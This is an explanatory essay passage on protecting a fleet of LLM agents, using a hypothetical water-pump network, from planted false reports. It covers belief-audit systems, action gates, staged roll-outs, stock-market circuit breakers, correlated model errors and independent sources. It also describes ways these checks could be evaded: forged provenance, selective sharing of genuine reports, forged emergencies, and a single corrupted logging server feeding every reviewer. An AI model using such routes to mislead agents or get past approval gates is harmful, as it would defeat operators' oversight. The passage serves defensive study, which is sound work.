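A fleet could check each proposed change to an agent's beliefs instead of checking messages. Li and colleagues at the University of Liverpool propose a design for this called the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System, or EB-MAS. It stores each belief in a record outside the language model, together with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it and the reliability of its sources. The language model can only propose a change. Other software traces the evidence to its original sources and then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it.

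The largest change the system allows is

η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

where η sets the overall scale, Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, and r is the risk that pressure or repetition is driving the change. Take η = 1, Q = 0.5, u = 0.2 and r = 0.4. The limit is then 0.24. If ten summaries of a planted report would have lowered an acting agent's credence in B from 0.98 to 0.02, it would fall only to 0.74 and the pump would stay on B.

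Two further checks would stop the summaries from weakening the belief over several rounds. The first counts sources that share an origin as one. The second compares the total change in a belief with all the evidence gathered for it, so that many small steps can't add up to an unsupported conclusion.

The limit also applies to true reports. A correction with the same scores could raise a deceived agent's credence only from 0.02 to 0.26. Li and colleagues intend strong, verified evidence to permit large corrections, but the system must be able to recognise it. The factor 1 − u is also questionable because it allows the smallest changes when an agent is most uncertain, which is when new evidence should usually change its credence the most.

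EB-MAS is mainly a proposal. The simulations in the main text assume how beliefs respond to manipulation, so they illustrate the idea without testing it. Li and colleagues also built a prototype and tried it on single agents. In the most relevant test, an agent running GPT-4o-mini received information over four rounds, and the prototype determined whether the agent's beliefs should change.

| Defence | Unsafe changes accepted, out of 240 |
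|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of verified sources | 24 |
| Classifier trained on where claims came from | 20 |
| EB-MAS without the shared-origin and total-change checks | 74 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 |

Full EB-MAS also let through all 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. The two checks clearly prevented the failures, since removing them brought back every one. But the test cases consisted of shared origins, repeated persuasion, gradual shifts in meaning and excessive total change, which are the patterns these checks test for. A perfect score therefore doesn't show how the system would handle an attacker who knew the rules. In a separate test with 400 attacks through tools and memory, EB-MAS reduced the agent's use of the attacker's tool from 6.5% of cases to zero, but so did a simple list of trusted tools.

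Li and colleagues' paper is about groups of agents, but they have not tested the design on a group. They also treat whether sources are truthful as a separate question, and leave forged provenance and corrupted source registries to future tests. An outsider who could file a false report under a trusted testing agent's name might therefore get past the audit.

Selective sharing would probably get past the audit too. The five unlucky reports are genuine, have five separate origins, and together support the conclusion that B is worse. The audit would catch the problem only if it also recorded that fifteen other reports existed.

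## Checks between belief and action

Suppose every earlier defence has failed, and all hundred acting agents are convinced that setting B is worse. The network is still protected, because no pump has changed yet. The operator can keep it protected with an action gate, a check that an action must pass whatever the agents believe.

### A lie that never reached the record

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested such a check in a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow, where five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. When an agent tries to act, separate software compares the attempt with the true state of the simulated world, then either adds the act to a permanent record or rejects it with a reason.

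In nine of 21 week-long runs, the researchers sent all five agents the same lie at the same moment. The other twelve runs were controls without the lie. The lie described a batch of ore that had never existed, and was designed so that any agent that believed it would try to act on it. The nine runs with the lie differed only in how the agents treated the source.

| Agents' attitude to the source | What happened to the lie | Futile attempts in each run |
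|---|---|---|
| Trusting | All five believed it | 961, 837, 877 |
| No trust check at all | All five believed it | 884, 992, 897 |
| Distrusting | All five rejected it | 0, 0, 0 |

The software rejected all 5,455 attempts, including seven that Marsden and colleagues couldn't trace fully to the lie. Nothing false entered the record, but the agents that believed the lie still wasted about nine hundred attempts a run. Only distrust prevented this waste. The researchers had set each agent's level of trust in advance, regardless of the message's content, so the distrusting agents would have rejected a true message from the same source too.

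The figure of nine hundred is little evidence of how language models would behave, because the deceived agents were fixed programs. They did not use refusals as evidence, so they kept trying the same impossible action all week. In a separate test, these programs retried about 41 times per run when someone else had reserved what they needed, while agents running a DeepSeek model tried between one and three times. Marsden and colleagues did not tell the DeepSeek agents the lie about the ore.

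The perfect record of refusals is also less impressive than it looks, because hauling ore that doesn't exist is impossible anyway, whereas a pump can always switch to A. The Copperhollow software also had a complete and correct account of the world to check against. If the water network's operator had one, the agents could simply read it. A gate for the pumps has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a possible act is wise. Marsden and colleagues add that no agent in their experiments was trying to get round the checks.

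### Testing again before switching

One gate would make each pump run ten new trials of B before it could switch to A, and allow the switch only if B failed more often than it succeeded. Even if B were better, each pump would have a 26% chance of being allowed to switch, so the gate would hold back 74 of the hundred pumps on average. Although the pumps share the same false belief, their trials are independent, so the chance that 60 or more would get through is about one in a trillion.

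If an agent could repeat the test whenever it failed to get permission, about 70 pumps would have switched after four attempts. The gate should therefore keep a running total for each pump and require, say, 15 more failures than successes before giving permission. If B is better, the chance that a pump ever reaches that margin is at most (9/11)¹⁵, or about 5%. If B is worse, a pump needs about 150 trials on average to reach it.

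The operator must also decide what the gate should do if the pressure sensor fails. In another Copperhollow experiment, saboteurs cut the supports in a mine, and a tribunal (also a fixed program) had to work out the cause of each collapse. When the researchers hid all the tool marks, a tribunal that could consult the residents' beliefs blamed an innocent party in 60 of 102 cases. A tribunal without access to those beliefs ruled all 102 unexplained. The beliefs did help once the researchers added a witness who had seen the sabotage. These results suggest that a gate without a measurement should leave the pump as it is rather than rely on the fleet's beliefs.

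### Limits, stages and approval

A limit on joint action needs no evidence about B. The network loses its protection once 60 pumps are off B, so a rule that at most 50 may be off B at once would prevent that harm. A limit on speed would only delay it. At five pumps an hour, a fleet that stayed deceived would reach the sixtieth pump after 12 hours. The software that enforces either limit must read the pumps' actual settings rather than the shared record, where an outsider could forge a list showing every pump still running B.

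Staged roll-out lets the operator learn from the first few changes before making the rest. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues recommend testing a new fleet in stages that gradually increase its exposure to real consequences. The operator could also stage a large change by an existing fleet, moving ten pumps to A and then pausing.

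The operator can base the stop rule on the 90 pumps still on B. If each runs ten trials during the pause, the operator gets 900 new results and can stop the roll-out if at least half are successes. Whether B is better or worse, this rule would give the wrong answer only about 0.1% of the time. Waiting for signs of harm instead would be useless, because the network stays protected until the sixtieth pump switches, so switching the first ten would appear safe.

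The last option is to ask a person to approve the plan. A person can catch problems the other gates miss, such as a plan that is odd for reasons nobody wrote into a rule. But the request would probably arrive with a summary stating that all hundred agents consider B worse, backed by the reports that misled them. An approver who reads only that has good reason to say yes, but might refuse after phoning the engineer at a test pump.

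### Circuit breakers in stock markets

American stock exchanges have had a gate on joint action since 1988, when they adopted market-wide circuit breakers in response to the previous year's crash. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The first two halts don't apply late in the afternoon. The rule applies regardless of why people are selling or whether they are right.

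The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, having done so only once before, in 1997. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the breaker worked as intended and appears to have calmed the market without doing harm. Representatives of the exchanges and advisers from trading firms wrote the report, so they were judging their own rules. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This doesn't show that the halts failed, since nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

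The main argument against circuit breakers is that they may speed up the fall they are meant to stop. An investor who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts, to avoid being stuck with shares until it ends. That selling pushes the price closer to the trigger, which gives others the same reason to sell. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive this "magnet effect" from a model and report data that fit it. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the data cover trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and show that prices swung more widely and trading increased as the market approached a trigger.

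China's experience was worse. It introduced a breaker with a 5% trigger in January 2016 and quickly abolished it after it halted trading on two of the first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the study of those two days, finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

Research by WFE, the exchanges' industry body, however, found evidence against a magnet effect. It examined individual stocks around the four American halts and found that traders tended to hold back just before them. Prices also steadied after trading resumed. The two sets of results may both be right, since WFE studied the final moments before four halts in ten days, while the other research covered all approaches to a trigger over several years. But so few halts in such a short period are weak evidence for either side.

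The magnet effect depends on people losing something if they act late. The acting agents' rule compares only A and B, so it gives them no such motive. But if agents that believed B was dangerous knew that only 50 pumps could switch, any that planned ahead would have a reason to ask early. Choosing at random among the requests would remove the advantage of being first. The type of trigger may also matter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in a mathematical model, that the magnet effect is weaker when a halt is triggered by volatility instead of the price level. The nearest equivalent for the pumps would be a halt triggered by how fast settings are changing rather than how many have changed.

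### What gates cost

Every gate described here would also obstruct a fleet whose belief was correct. If B began to burst pipes, a limit of five pumps an hour would mean taking 20 hours to move all hundred off B, and a total limit of 50 would leave half of them on B until someone lifted it. The running total would delay each pump by about 150 trials. In Vereckey's article, Chen makes the same point about markets, where a halt stops panic selling but also stops people with legitimate reasons to trade. He recommends setting the trigger by how much a market normally moves, and by that standard 5% was probably too tight for China.

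An operator can reduce the delay by making a gate strict in one direction only, so that pumps can return to B freely but leave it slowly. This works if one setting is known to be safe. If either setting could be dangerous, the operator has to guess which mistake would be worse. An emergency bypass would also shorten the delay, but an outsider who could forge pump reports might be able to forge the emergency too.

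Gates can also receive the same false data as the agents. A retest is worthless if the outsider controls the pressure sensor, and an outsider might even want a gate to close, for example to stop agents from shutting off a burst main. The exchanges worried about a milder version of this problem. One company calculates the index that can halt the entire American market, so the MWCB Working Group recommended that a second organisation calculate it independently. It also recommended that major trading firms take part in a yearly test of the halts. A fleet's operator would be wise to have the data its gates use checked independently, and to test the gates every year because a gate that rarely closes can stop working without anyone noticing.

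### Whether different models make different mistakes

Running the fleet on several models, or having a second model review each decision, may let an operator do without some of these gates, but only if the models make different mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

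Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert such correlations into a number of independent judges. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, then together they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. They had language models choose the better of two responses, and compared several panels on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one model | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
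|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

With a correlation of 0.56 between judges' errors, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Adding weak models made the panel's errors more independent, but the three strong models still gave the best answers. An operator who wants both accuracy and independence has few models to choose from.

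Agents that carry out tasks show the same pattern. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another and ordinary software scored both. When the two agents ran on the same model, each failed in just under 40% of tasks, and both failed in 36%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in about 15%. Part of this overlap could come from the handoff, since the second agent worked from the first one's output, but agents that never saw each other's work also failed together. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different company brought no consistent further benefit.

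Other results also suggest that a model's maker is a poor guide to which errors it will share with another model. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), all the models worked from the same evidence, and an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than an auditor from the same family did.

The overlap isn't complete. On 500 everyday calculation problems in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), correlations between five models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. It may be possible to choose models that differ more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models structured their answers to open-ended prompts, and used this to pick groups of five. On ten benchmarks, majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred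 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They attribute the small size of this gain partly to how little the available models differ.

These figures all describe unplanned errors. An outsider could test false reports on several models and plant only one that fooled them all, so using different models would probably protect a fleet less against an attack than against accidents.

### Separate sources

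Even models with completely independent errors would fail together if they all read the same false report. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two problems. Suppose many agents read one source and average their conclusions. As their number grows, the variance of the average error falls only to

σ² + γν²

where σ² is the variance of the source's own error, ν² is the variance of the error each agent adds in reading it, and γ is the correlation between different agents' reading errors. If both variances are 1 and γ is 0.5, one agent has a variance of 2 and a million have 1.5. Varied models could at best reduce γ to zero and the variance to 1. Only another source could reduce it further.

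*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this idea to approvals by counting the smallest number of faulty sources that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the reviewers read the same data feed, that number is one. The method treats human and agent reviewers the same way. Adding a sixth reviewer while still requiring three approvals can't raise the number, because it only adds another way to reach three approvals.

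He and Yu also simulated reviewers deciding by two votes out of three when a source was faulty:

| Reviewers | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| One model, one source | 97.3% |
| Three models, one source | 96.8% |
| One model, three sources | 6.7% |
| Three models, three sources | 6.7% |

These figures follow largely from how He and Yu programmed the simulation. The reviewers were random draws, not language models, and only one of the separate sources failed. He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them. In one task, a monitoring service wrongly shows that nobody is using a database that an agent wants to delete, while the network traffic and the database's own log show active users. If three reviewers each checked a different one of these sources, the two who saw active users could outvote the third.

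The water network could apply this by sending the test results to approvers over a direct line from the test pumps, separate from the shared record. An outsider would then have to corrupt both the line and the record. But two feeds that look separate may draw on the same logging server, and one false entry there would reach every reviewer. He and Yu therefore recommend treating sources as shared unless the operator knows they are separate.
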